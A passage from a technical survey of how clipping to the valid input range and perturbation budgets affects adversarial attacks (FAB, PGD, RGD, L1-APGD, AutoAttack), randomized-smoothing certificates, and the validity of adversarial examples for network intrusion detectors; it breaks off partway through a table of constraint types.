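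For the earlier pixels 0.50, 0.98 and 0.00, with g = (1, 2, −1) and a margin of 0.3, the smallest L2 change without the valid range is (0.05, 0.10, −0.05). Clipping reduces it to (0.05, 0.02, 0), which closes only 0.09 of the margin. Hein and Andriushchenko's method gives (0.26, 0.02, 0), which closes all of it. Nearly all of this change is in the mid-grey pixel, because the second pixel can rise by only 0.02 and the third cannot fall below 0.

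In L∞, the solution is a clipped FGSM step with the smallest ε that reduces the margin to zero. For a linear model, clipping therefore doesn't make the direction of an L∞ attack any worse, but the attack needs a larger ε. In an L1 attack, clipping can remove the whole perturbation.

A valid solution may not exist. In the example, the three pixels can close a margin of at most 0.54, so they cannot close a margin of 0.6. Even when a valid solution exists, it does not guarantee an error on a real network, because the network's scores are not linear. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore searched over the size of the margin until they found a point on the actual boundary between classes.

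### The FAB attack

FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, builds this calculation into an iterative attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe its main loop:

1. Approximate the classifier as linear at the current image, and pick the class whose boundary is nearest.
2. Find the nearest valid point on that boundary, once from the current image and once from the original. If the boundary has no valid point, use the corner of the valid range that comes closest to it.
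3. Take a weighted average of the two results, which keeps the attack close to the original image. Step slightly past the boundary, and clip.
4. If the model now makes an error, record the image and move a tenth of the way back to the original. Then repeat.

DeepFool instead finds the nearest point on the decision boundary without considering the valid range, then clips the result. It stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each, with 100 restarts for PGD and FAB. For L1, they used SparseFool instead of DeepFool. The table gives the models' average robust accuracy under each attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

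| Norm | DeepFool or SparseFool | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% | 45.5% |
| L2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| L1 | 64.5% | 49.5% | 29.5% |

FAB wasn't always the strongest attack. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD gave slightly lower accuracies than FAB in L∞ (26.9% versus 27.8%) and L2 (31.8% versus 33.2%).

It is hard to say how much of FAB's advantage comes from its treatment of the valid range. Croce and Hein added its other features one by one and found that each helped, but every version they tested already included the range in the calculation. Some of the advantage comes from the scale of the model's logits, which affects PGD's cross-entropy loss but not FAB. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD and 0.3% under FAB. Dividing the model's logits by a million and using a larger step lowered the PGD figure to 2.5%. The valid range was the same throughout,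 so most of that gap came from the logits' scale.

### Two clips in one attack

An attack with a fixed budget has to keep the perturbed input within both the budget and the valid range. PGD clips to the budget first and then to the valid range. In L∞, the order makes no difference because each pixel's two allowed intervals, from x − ε to x + ε and from 0 to 1, both contain the original value x and so overlap.

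- If the attack pushes the pixel above both upper limits, either order leaves it at the lower of the two.
- If the pixel is above only one upper limit, only that clip changes it. The pixel moves to that limit, which is inside the other interval, so the other clip leaves it there.
- The same argument works for the lower limits.

When the budget limits each pixel's change to ε, clipping to the budget and then to the valid range gives the same result as clipping in the reverse order. Suppose ε = 0.1, the maximum valid value is 1.00, and an attack moves a pixel from 0.98 to 1.20. Clipping to the budget first gives 1.08, and clipping to the range then gives 1.00. Clipping to the range first gives 1.00, which is already within the budget. Both orders give the exact projection onto the feasible set because they move each pixel to its nearest allowed value.

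With an L2 budget, the order in which an attack enforces the budget and the valid range matters, because the pixels share the budget. Suppose two pixels start at 0.98 and 0.50, the L2 budget is 0.1, and the attack's step would increase both by 0.3. To meet only the budget, the attack scales down the whole perturbation.

| Method | Change at 0.98 | Change at 0.50 | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget first, then range | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
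| Range first, then budget | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Exact projection | 0.020 | 0.098 | 0.100 |

All three results are valid, but the first leaves about a quarter of the budget unused, and the second changes the bright pixel less than it could within the valid range. Wang and colleagues derive the exact projection for several norms, and Croce and Hein work out the L1 case in detail. The projection is easy to calculate for the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels changed. It first clips to the valid range, then keeps the changes that bring the result closest to the proposed perturbation.

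Shirian and colleagues also point out that clipping a perturbation only once, at the end of an attack, removes some of the change without letting the optimiser move it to other pixels. If the attack then fails, we can't tell whether it could have succeeded within the limits. For their capped L1 attacks, they therefore projected the starting perturbation and the result of every later step onto the set that satisfies all the limits together.

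When a paper reports that clipping weakens an attack, "clipping" can refer to either the valid pixel range or the perturbation budget. At ε = 8/255, the valid range prevents few pixels from changing by the full ε unless the image has many saturated pixels, whereas PGD can move most pixels to the edge of the budget within a few steps. Most research on how clipping affects PGD is therefore about the budget, although some mechanisms apply to both limits.

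### Why PGD uses the sign of the gradient

Taking the sign of the gradient discards its magnitude, so a pixel with a large effect on the loss and a pixel with almost none both move by the same step α. For a linear loss, this is still the right choice in L∞, as in FGSM. A step proportional to the raw gradient barely moves pixels with small gradients.

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary PGD with PGD using raw gradients on a robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. After seven steps, ordinary PGD had moved 86.9% of the pixels to the edge of the budget, while raw-gradient PGD had moved 59.1%. The network's accuracy was 43.19% under ordinary PGD and 44.54% under raw-gradient PGD.

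They trace part of the problem to the clip. Ordinary PGD starts each step from the clipped perturbation. With raw gradients, this discards the information that made them worth using. Their own method, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a second, hidden perturbation that it never clips:

```
PGD with raw gradients:  δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε) + α · gradient at x + clip(δ, −ε, ε)
RGD:                     δ ← δ              + α · gradient at x + clip(δ, −ε, ε)
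```

Suppose that ε is 0.1 and an attack updates one pixel by +0.50 and then by −0.15. If the attack carries the clipped value forward, the pixel's perturbation is 0.10 after the first update and −0.05 after the second, so the smaller second update outweighs the larger first one. RGD carries forward a hidden, unclipped value, which is 0.50 and then 0.35, so the model receives a perturbation of 0.10 both times.

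RGD resembles clipping inside the objective, but it still updates pixels that are beyond the limit. It takes the gradient at the clipped image and adds it directly to the hidden perturbation, without multiplying by the derivative of the clip, which is zero beyond the limit. These pixels can therefore return to the valid range, though it may take several steps.

On the same network, RGD lowered the accuracy to 42.88%, even though it took fewer pixels to the edge than ordinary PGD did (70.6%). Yang and colleagues then ran seven-step attacks in 19 combinations of model, dataset and budget, after tuning the step size for each method. RGD lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD in 17 combinations, by at most 1.15 percentage points, and matched it in the other two. The hidden perturbation made a bigger difference to raw gradients. In the most extreme case, a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 16/255 had an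 accuracy of 19.11% under raw gradients with clipping, 14.19% under ordinary PGD and 13.37% under RGD. Raw gradients with clipping still beat ordinary PGD in four of the 19 combinations.

Yang and colleagues also prove an inequality for a small network with one hidden layer, and take it to mean that larger changes to the perturbation lead to larger increases in the loss. But the inequality only sets an upper limit on the increase, so a larger change allows a larger increase without guaranteeing one. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the inequality.

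RGD's advantage also shrinks as the attack gets longer. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first two steps of a 100-step APGD attack with RGD steps, the final accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points across eleven models. In a full-length evaluation, it therefore matters little whether the attack uses the sign of the gradient or a hidden perturbation. Yang and colleagues' formulas clip only to the perturbation budget, so none of these results measures the effect of the valid range.

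### When the steps repeat

Sign steps can also make PGD repeat earlier steps. With a fixed step size, each pixel can take only a limited number of values, and clipping keeps returning pixels to the same edge. Each step depends only on the current image, and nothing is random after the starting point, so if PGD returns to an image it has already visited, it repeats everything that followed.

An iterative attack can reach a point where further steps only repeat perturbations it has already tried. For example, suppose the budget is 8 levels on the 0–255 scale and the step size is 2. If one pixel is at +8 and its gradient still points up, each step moves it to +10 and clipping returns it to +8. If the loss for a second pixel is highest at +1, that pixel moves from 0 to +2, overshooting the maximum, then moves back to 0 and keeps alternating between the two values.

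Doldo and colleagues' version of PGD stops as soon as the model makes an error or the perturbation repeats. They tested it on twelve robust models from RobustBench, with up to 1,000 steps per image, and got exactly the same robust accuracies as with full-length PGD. Stopping early saved 90% to 96% of the steps for seven of the models, but less than 2% for two CIFAR-100 models, because PGD rarely repeated itself within 1,000 steps.

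The number of steps a paper reports can therefore exaggerate how much of the feasible set the attack searched. On one CIFAR-10 model, for images that survived the attack, the median number of steps before it reached a cycle was 33 out of 1,000, and the other 967 would have added nothing. However, cycles seem to waste computation more than they weaken the attack. Doldo and colleagues also ran a 500-step version that jumped to a new random point whenever it found a cycle. It lowered accuracy by at most a further 0.34 points on the seven CIFAR models they tried.

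The cycles they observed were all on the edge of the perturbation budget, and their description of PGD doesn't include clipping to the valid range. But the argument also applies to clipping, because a clip at 0 or 1 returns a pixel to the same value each time, and the next step still depends only on the current image.

### Letting the attack leave the feasible set

A more general objection is that projection undoes the attack's progress. The loss in PGD doesn't include the clip, so its gradient may keep pointing out of the feasible set while the adversarial examples inside it lie in another direction. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, therefore allow the attack to leave the feasible set and add a penalty for doing so. This method takes both limits into account:

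```
overrun     = distance by which a pixel is outside the interval that both limits allow
objective   = w · (misclassification loss) + (1 − w) · (sum of squared overruns)
```

The attack, CGD, minimises this objective with Adam. The weight w starts at 0.1 and halves at every step in which some pixel is further outside the limits than a threshold, which shrinks during the attack. Pixels can therefore go further outside the limits early in the attack, and the penalty later brings them back. At every step, CGD still clips a copy of the image to both limits, after rounding it to 8-bit values, and tests this copy on the model. The attack counts as successful only if the model makes an error on the copy.

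Lin and colleagues ran targeted attacks of 100 steps on seven robust CIFAR-10 models, with 20 random starts and two budgets. They also introduced a new misclassification loss, which lowers every logit above the target's instead of only the highest. At ε = 16/255, APGD with the new loss found 0.6% to 4.5% more adversarial examples than APGD with the best of three older losses, and CGD found 1.2% to 5.1% more than the same baseline. Most of the improvement came from the loss, while CGD itself added roughly 0.3% to 1.3%. CGD beat APGD with the new loss in 139 of 140 sets of attacks at this budget. Over both datasets and all budgets, CGD's advantage was statistically significant in 11 of 16 tests.

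This small gain also reflects differences between CGD and APGD other than the removal of projection. CGD uses Adam and the size of the gradient, and Lin and colleagues tuned its starting threshold for each model, while APGD needs no such tuning. Theory also suggests that removing projection should have only a modest effect. In L∞, clipping one pixel doesn't change the others, and if the loss is roughly linear over a single step, the clipped sign step is the best valid step of that size. Projection can then misdirect the attack only to the extent that the loss is nonlinear over the step.

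### Clipping in single-step training

In adversarial training, clipping can affect the model itself. Training on PGD examples is expensive, so some researchers use FGSM instead. This sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM. A common remedy, RS-FGSM, adds random noise η before the step and clips the result to the budget around the original image. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, propose a version with more noise and no such clip:

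```
RS-FGSM:  x′ = clip( x + η + α · sign(g), x − ε, x + ε )    noise up to ε
N-FGSM:   x′ = x + η + α · sign(g)                          noise up to 2ε
```

The clip limits the noise and the step to a single shared budget. If the noise moves a pixel by +0.8ε and the step adds another ε, the clip leaves only 0.2ε of the step. With uniform noise of up to ε and a step of ε, the clip leaves 75% of the step on average. With noise of up to 2ε, it leaves only 50%, measured as the change from the clipped noise alone. The training images then look more like images with random noise, and the model learns less about attacks from them. de Jorge and colleagues measured the same shrinkage during training on CIFAR-10. They found that models trained with the clip were less robust at ε = 8/255 than models trained without it, and that this gap widened with more noise.

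Removing the clip without adding noise does not preserve robust accuracy. Plain FGSM training uses neither clipping nor noise, and in the paper's experiments it ended at zero robust accuracy even with larger steps. With noise of up to ε, robust accuracy was 49.68% at a step of 1.25ε but zero at 1.5ε.

De Jorge and colleagues tested each model on ImageNet with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, and the difference was modest. At ε = 6/255, robust accuracy was 17.12% with N-FGSM, 16.49% with RS-FGSM and 0.08% with plain FGSM. At 2/255, plain FGSM did slightly better than N-FGSM (38.21% against 38.07%).

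These results concern the budget, because N-FGSM removes the clip around the original image. They also apply only to training, where an example that exceeds the budget can still be useful.

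## Why clipping costs most under an L1 budget

Under an L∞ budget, PGD can clip to the budget and then to the valid range without wasting any of it. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein showed that both earlier L1 versions of PGD used the same two steps and wasted part of the budget as a result. They replaced the two steps with an exact projection and designed a new attack around it.

### A diamond with a corner cut off

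For a two-pixel image with the values (0.9, 0.5) and an L1 budget of 0.5, the L1 ball is a diamond with corners at (1.4, 0.5), (0.4, 0.5), (0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 0.0). Cutting the diamond at 1.0, the maximum valid pixel value, removes the corner at (1.4, 0.5) and leaves a vertical edge from (1.0, 0.1) to (1.0, 0.9), with a new corner at each end. At (1.0, 0.9), the first pixel has risen by 0.1, the most it can, and the second has risen by 0.4, using the rest of the budget.

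The new corners matter because a linear loss always has a maximum at a corner of such a shape. With three pixels, the ball is an octahedron, and the valid range can cut off several of its six corners. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 12, the range cuts off all the original corners. At any remaining corner that uses the whole budget, at least 12 pixels have moved to the end of the range and at most one has moved part of the way. A good L1 attack must be able to reach these corners.

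### Why projecting and then clipping wastes budget

Suppose the attack's next step leads to (1.9, 0.9), changing the two pixels by 1.0 and 0.4. The total change of 1.4 exceeds the budget ε = 0.5. Projection onto an L1 ball shrinks every change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, with λ chosen so that the total equals ε. Here λ is 0.5, which leaves changes of 0.5 and 0. The projected point is (1.4, 0.5), and clipping moves it to (1.0, 0.5), so the attack now uses 0.1 of its budget.

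This result is valid, because clipping only moves pixels back towards their original values. But λ was calculated as if the first pixel could rise by 0.5. To fit that change within the L1 budget, the projection cancelled a valid change in the second pixel, and the clip then removed most of the change in the first.

The exact projection limits each change to the room the pixel has before adding up the total:

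```
change in pixel i = max(0, min(|proposed change| − λ, room))

λ = 0 if the changes then total at most ε;
otherwise λ is the value that makes them total exactly ε
```

In the example, the two pixels can increase by at most 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 0, they increase by 0.1 and 0.4, which uses the whole budget of 0.5. The exact projection is therefore (1.0, 0.9), which is one of the new corners.

Croce and Hein proved in their Lemma 2.1 that the exact projection never uses less of the budget than projecting onto the ball and then clipping. The two methods give the same point if the proposed point is within the budget, or if its projection onto the ball is already valid. Otherwise, the exact projection uses strictly more if it uses the whole budget, or if it leaves some unused but the proposed point changes at least one pixel to a value inside the valid range.

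More steps don't necessarily recover the lost budget. Suppose the gradient stays the same, so the attack adds (1.0, 0.4) again and moves from (1.0, 0.5) to (2.0, 0.9). The ball projection then moves it to (1.4, 0.5), and the clip puts it back at (1.0, 0.5). The attack stays there as long as the gradient keeps this direction. With steps a quarter as long, it converges to (1.0, 0.75), which still leaves 0.15 of the budget unused. With the exact projection, both step sizes lead to (1.0, 0.9).

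The two-stage routine also wastes budget in L2, as the earlier example showed, but the problem is milder. Projection onto an L2 ball multiplies all the changes by the same factor, so a small change shrinks but doesn't disappear. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the same proposal would become changes of 0.46 and 0.19, and clipping would leave 0.10 and 0.19. The second pixel keeps nearly half of its proposed change. It loses the whole change in L1 because the projection subtracts the same amount from every change, which reduces small ones to zero.

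### Clipping before projecting

Clipping to the valid range first and then projecting onto the L1 ball also avoids the waste. The result is still valid because the projection only makes changes smaller. The table compares all three methods on the same proposal, with the original budget and a smaller one.

| Method | Result at ε = 0.5 | Spent | Result at ε = 0.3 | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then clip | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.1 |
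| Clip, then ball | (1.0, 0.9) | 0.5 | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.3 |
| Exact projection | (1.0, 0.9) | 0.5 | (1.0, 0.7) | 0.3 |

Clipping first always uses as much of the budget as the exact projection. If the clipped changes fit within the budget, both methods keep them, and if they don't, both reduce the total to exactly ε. But the two methods can distribute the budget differently among the pixels. At ε = 0.3, clipping first reduces the change in the first pixel to zero, even though the attack proposed its largest change there.

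Shirian and Vadaei tested how much this difference matters by comparing their attack, which clips first, with a version that uses the exact projection. The exact projection barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 19.6% to 19.4% on CIFAR-10, from 37.9% to 37.7% on CIFAR-100, and from 36.8% to 37.2% on ImageNet. However, their attacks also capped the change to each pixel at around 12/255. With such a small cap, few pixels run out of room in the valid range, so the two methods might differ more in an ordinary L1 attack. Croce and Hein compared the exact projection only with the order that wastes budget.

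The exact projection takes little computation. Croce and Hein find λ by sorting two numbers per pixel, which takes time proportional to d log d, the same as projecting onto the L1 ball alone. Wang and colleagues derived the form of the solution in 2019 but gave no algorithm. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 steps of the new attack took 27 seconds, compared with about 25 seconds for SLIDE, an older L1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh that projects and then clips.

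### When the loss is largest

How much of each step is lost to clipping depends on how many pixels the step changes. With an L1 step length of 12, changing 31 pixels moves each by 0.39, which often takes them out of the valid range, while changing 614 pixels moves each by only 0.02.

Croce and Hein simulated such steps on random images with uniformly distributed pixel values. When a step changed fewer than 50 pixels, projecting and then clipping usually left the attack far inside the L1 ball, while the exact projection kept it on the surface. SLIDE falls in this range because it changes the 1% of pixels with the largest gradients, which is 31 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

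### How many pixels the best step changes

As described earlier, the best L1 step for a linear loss moves the pixel with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the pixel with the next largest, until the budget runs out. Suppose the pixels are 0.50, 0.98 and 0.00, their gradients are 1, 2 and −1, and the budget is 0.3. The third pixel would have to decrease to raise the loss, but it is already at 0. The best step therefore raises the second pixel by 0.02 and the first by 0.28, which raises the loss by 0.32. A step that ignored the range would put the whole budget on the second pixel, and after clipping it would raise the loss by only 0.04.

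Croce and Hein calculated how many pixels such a step changes on average. They assumed that pixel values are independent and uniformly distributed, so the room r in the direction of the gradient is uniform too. The step needs more than m pixels exactly when the first m have too little room to absorb the budget. This gives:

```
expected number = 1 + Σ P(r₁ + … + r_m < ε),   for m = 1 to d − 1
```

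A lower bound follows from two facts. The probability is 1 as long as m is at most ε, because no pixel has room for more than 1. It is at least ½ as long as m is at most 2ε, because a sum of m such values has a median of m/2. Adding up these terms gives:

```
expected number ≥ (⌊3ε⌋ + 1) / 2
```

Here ⌊3ε⌋ means 3ε rounded down. One sentence of the paper has −1 in place of +1, but the proposition and its proof both have +1. For ε = 12, the bound is 18.5.

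At ε = 12, the exact average is 24.67 pixels, slightly more than the 2ε = 24 estimated from an average room of 0.5 per pixel. The last pixel usually moves only part of the way to its limit, so the pixels in the step have a total room slightly above 12. The excess averages about 1/3, which makes the average total about 12.33, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 24.67.

This result partly justifies the older attacks, which spread each step over many pixels because changing one pixel at a time was too slow. The best step within the valid range is also spread over many pixels. But how many pixels it changes depends on the image and the gradient, so any fixed number will suit some images better than others.

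### The L1-APGD attack

An attack that changed only about 24 of 3,072 values per step would explore the feasible set slowly, and most attacks run for only about 100 steps. Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, therefore starts with broad steps and narrows them as it goes:

1. The first steps change the fifth of the pixels with the largest gradients, all by the same amount, with a total step length of ε. The attack applies the exact projection after every step.
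2. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack counts how many pixels differ from the original in the best point so far, and divides this count by 1.5. The result is the number of pixels that the next steps change.
3. If that number has fallen by no more than 5% since the last check, the attack divides the step length by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, it resets the step length to ε and continues from the best point.

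These rules don't set a final number of pixels, but the average was around 2ε towards the end of a run, as the calculation for the best step would suggest.

The full version also begins with a larger budget than the threat model allows. It spends 30% of its iterations within a radius of 3ε, 30% within 2ε and the last 40% within ε, always inside the valid range. After each of the first two phases, the attack projects its result onto the next, smaller set and continues from there. The points with the highest loss tend to lie on the corners and edges of the feasible set, which are hard to reach by small steps along its surface, but they are in the interior of a larger ball.

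### How much of the improvement comes from the projection

Croce and Hein ran each attack for 100 iterations against two robust models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, once with the exact projection and once with the two-stage routine. The exact projection gave higher loss and lower robust accuracy in almost every case. The gain was slight for SLIDE and the L1 version of PGD by Maini, Wong and Kolter, and larger for L1-APGD, especially on a model trained to resist L2 attacks.

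L1-APGD also beat both older attacks when they used the exact projection, so part of its advantage must come from its choice of pixels and step lengths. In another experiment, SLIDE's strength depended on how many pixels it changed at each step. On one of Maini and colleagues' models, robust accuracy under SLIDE was 71.7% when each step changed 0.1% of the pixels, 53.8% at the default of 1%, 51.8% at 3% and 64.7% at 10%. L1-APGD lowered accuracy to 50.4% without tuning, and it beat the best of five SLIDE settings on 11 of 12 models.

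The valid range therefore determines where the projection in an L1 attack should put the image, and it also changes how many pixels a good step should move. The comparison of projections measures only the first effect.

### L1-AutoAttack and the published accuracies

Croce and Hein then built an L1 version of AutoAttack. It runs L1-APGD five times with each of two losses, plus FAB and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

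The original Square Attack creates a candidate on the surface of the budget ball and clips it to the valid range, which worked poorly in L1. The new version triples the proposed perturbation and projects it exactly onto the feasible set, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels. It beat every black-box attack in the comparison on 12 CIFAR-10 models. On one model with misleading gradients, the new version lowered accuracy to 20.2%, while a single run of L1-APGD left accuracy at 41.4%.

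Earlier papers had reported an L1 robust accuracy for five models. The table compares these figures with new measurements at ε = 12 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. SLIDE and B&B each had ten restarts. B&B is a 2019 attack by Brendel and colleagues that follows the boundary between classes.

| Model | Reported | SLIDE | B&B | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0% | 52.3% | 49.0% | 46.8% |
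| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.63% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, retrained | 81.18% | 19.9% | 15.7% | 15.1% |

The two largest drops have little to do with the new projection. Xu and Yang's model fell from 59.63% to 13.9% under SLIDE, which still used the two-stage routine, so the attacks in the original evaluation must have been much weaker than those available by 2021. The same seems true of Kim and colleagues' model, although the comparison is less direct. They could not share their network for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained a new one with the published code. The new network's accuracy on unaltered images was 81.9%, barely above the robust accuracy the original paper reported.

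For the other three models, the drops were 3.1 to 7.2 percentage points, and B&B alone accounts for most or all of each drop. A careful evaluator could therefore have found most of the overestimate with an existing attack. This doesn't show that the valid range is unimportant, because B&B also includes the range in each of its steps. When Croce and Hein combined the best results of five older attacks, the accuracies were within 0.7 points of L1-AutoAttack's on all five models, but L1-AutoAttack needed less than half as much computation and no tuning.

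### Training against L1 attacks

The new attack made a clearer difference in training. Maini and colleagues had found that adversarial training with an L1 version of PGD produced a model with less than 8% robust accuracy at ε = 12. Croce and Hein saw a similar failure when they trained with ten-step SLIDE. The model stayed robust to SLIDE, but partway through training its accuracy under L1-APGD fell close to zero. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, usually occurs in training with single-step attacks.

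Training with ten-step L1-APGD did not collapse, and the resulting model had 60.3% robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the next best model. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE caused the collapse by changing a fixed number of pixels, which makes the training examples all alike. Changing 5% of the pixels instead of 1% also prevented the collapse, but the final robustness was only about 50%. They did not test whether the exact projection alone would have prevented it.

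### L1 attacks since 2021

L1-APGD is still a standard choice in 2026, but it is not always the strongest attack. Shirian and colleagues ran three L1 attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers for 100 steps with a budget of 20. On the vision transformer mentioned earlier, the success rates were 63.5% for L1-APGD, 71.1% for SLIDE with its original projection, and 76.0% for FMN, which looks for the smallest successful change by adjusting its budget as it runs. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, L1-APGD did better than SLIDE (89.0% against 86.3%), but FMN was still highest at 89.7%.

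Repeating the attack from new starting points helps. On 700 ImageNet images, five runs of L1-APGD raised its success rate on the ResNet-50 from 88.7% to 92.4%.

The same study shows how much clipping only at the end can weaken an L1 attack. Shirian and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a total L1 budget of 4 and limited the change to each pixel to 16/255. They enforced the per-pixel limit either by an exact projection at every step or by clipping the finished perturbation.

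| Attack | Clip at the end | Exact projection at every step |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

FMN is probably affected more because it stops at the smallest change that works, so removing almost any part of that change restores the correct label. L1-APGD uses a larger budget, which leaves some margin. The clip here limits how much each pixel can change, and that limit is much narrower than the valid range, so these figures overstate the effect of clipping to the range alone. Either clip weakens an L1 attack when applied late, because the attack relies on large changes to a few pixels and the clip reduces them.

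Some newer attacks avoid projection. Auto-Frank-Wolfe, by Boreiko and colleagues, finds the best target point while accounting for the valid range, then moves part of the way towards it. The feasible set contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members, so no correction is needed. The method only covers norms with an exponent p above 1, which excludes L1. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, used p = 1.01 in place of L1 because smaller values caused numerical problems.

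### Certificates that use the valid range

Randomized smoothing gives lower bounds on robust accuracy, whereas attacks can only give upper bounds. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a proof guarantees that no change within a certain radius can alter the result. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guarantee of at least that radius.

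For L1, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) obtained its best results with uniform noise. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70% at a radius of 0.5, 33% at 2.5 and 18% at 4. The best earlier method, which used Laplace noise, reached 61%, 11% and 3% at the same radii. These guarantees hold only with high probability, because they depend on a random sample of noisy copies of each input. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) introduced a method with deterministic guarantees.

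A certificate that ignores the valid range has to allow for changes that no valid image could contain. Suppose the noise for each pixel is uniform between −4 and 4, so the noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of 8. Changing the image moves the cube, and the share of votes for a class can fall by at most the fraction of the cube that moves outside its old position. With an L1 budget of 4, the worst case is to change a single pixel by 4, which moves half of the cube outside. To keep a majority after losing 50 percentage points, the winning class would need to start with more than 100% of the votes, so no certificate is possible at this radius.

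In a valid image, however, no pixel can change by more than 1. The worst case is then four pixels that each change by 1. The remaining overlap is (7/8)⁴, or 58.6%, so the class can lose at most 41.4 percentage points. With the same classifier and noise as before, a class with more than 91.4% of the votes is therefore certain to keep its majority.

This calculation shows why the valid range can help. In *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voracek and Hein (2023) derived new certification formulas that account for this range. They report significant improvements in certified L1 robustness without changing the classifiers or the noise. Their certificates don't cover inputs outside the valid range because, they argue, such inputs are trivial to detect.

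*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) has since reported a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the uniform-noise method. It calculates the effect of the noise on a local linear approximation of the network instead of sampling the network, so its guarantees depend on how accurate that approximation is. The largest radius in these comparisons is 4, a third of the budget of 12 that L1 attacks usually have on CIFAR-10.

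## Adversarial examples that fall outside the valid range

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, but counting successes on inputs that could never reach the model can make it look less robust. Measured robust accuracy is then no longer an upper bound on the true value.

An adversarial image is valid if it passes three tests:

1. Its distance from the original is at most ε.
2. Every pixel value lies in the valid range.
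3. The model still makes an error after someone saves the image in the format the model accepts and loads it again.

The third test matters because attacks compute with continuous numbers, while most image files hold whole numbers. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists JPEG, PNG and BMP as integer formats, whereas TIFF and OpenEXR can also store fractions. Validity therefore depends on how the attacker delivers the input, which is part of the threat model.

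### Network traffic that could not exist

The best-known figure for invalid examples comes from network security. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) studied intrusion detectors, which classify network connections as normal or malicious. They used NSL-KDD, a standard dataset that describes each connection by features such as its duration, protocol and service. They scaled the numerical features to a common range and one-hot encoded the categorical ones, giving each category its own yes-or-no column. A TCP connection, for example, has a 1 in the TCP column and a 0 in the UDP and ICMP columns.

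Grini and colleagues attacked a neural network with three hidden layers, perturbing only malicious connections. They used seven attacks: FGSM, its iterative version BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, JSMA (which changes only a few features), and ZOO (which estimates gradients from the model's outputs). They then rounded the yes-or-no columns and discarded any connection with more than one protocol, or with a service or status flag that did not fit the protocol.

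For the worst attack, 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the fewest invalid examples, while FGSM, BIM and PGD produced many because they change every feature. Suppose a connection's protocol columns are (1, 0, 0), meaning TCP, and FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes them to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Clipping doesn't change these values because they all lie between 0 and 1, but they are still invalid because a connection uses exactly one protocol. Rounding restores (1, 0, 0), which removes the attack's change to these columns.

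Removing invalid examples reduced what Grini and colleagues call severity by 52.49% to 99.84% for most attacks. They don't define the term, but it appears to be the percentage of malicious examples that a model misses. They also tested the examples on other models:

| Model | PGD, before and after filtering | Carlini and Wagner, before and after | JSMA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.80 → 1.70 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 36.32 → 25.55 |
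| Random forest | 48.03 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 41.61 → 4.27 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 38.42 → 0.85 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 35.39 → 44.13 |
| Convolutional network | 54.38 → 0.16 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 23.83 → 9.98 |

The rise for k-nearest neighbours under JSMA is odd, since discarding examples can't create new successes. Either the percentage after filtering was calculated only over the remaining examples, or rounding turned some failures into successes.

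As printed, the filter accepts only TCP connections, so it would discard valid UDP traffic. It also does not check continuous features such as duration, so it could accept impossible values. The 80.3% is the highest rate among seven attacks on one dataset, and a different filter could change it considerably.

### Relations that clipping cannot repair

A range limit applies to one feature at a time, but many of the rules a record must satisfy to be possible involve several features. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) distinguish four kinds of constraint in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The examples below come mostly from their benchmark, described in *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024).

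| Constraint | Example | Can clipping enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A packet holds at most 1,500 bytes | Yes |
| Immutability | A loan applicant can't change the features the lender sets | Yes, with an interval of zero width |
| Type | A one-hot column is 0 or 1 | No |
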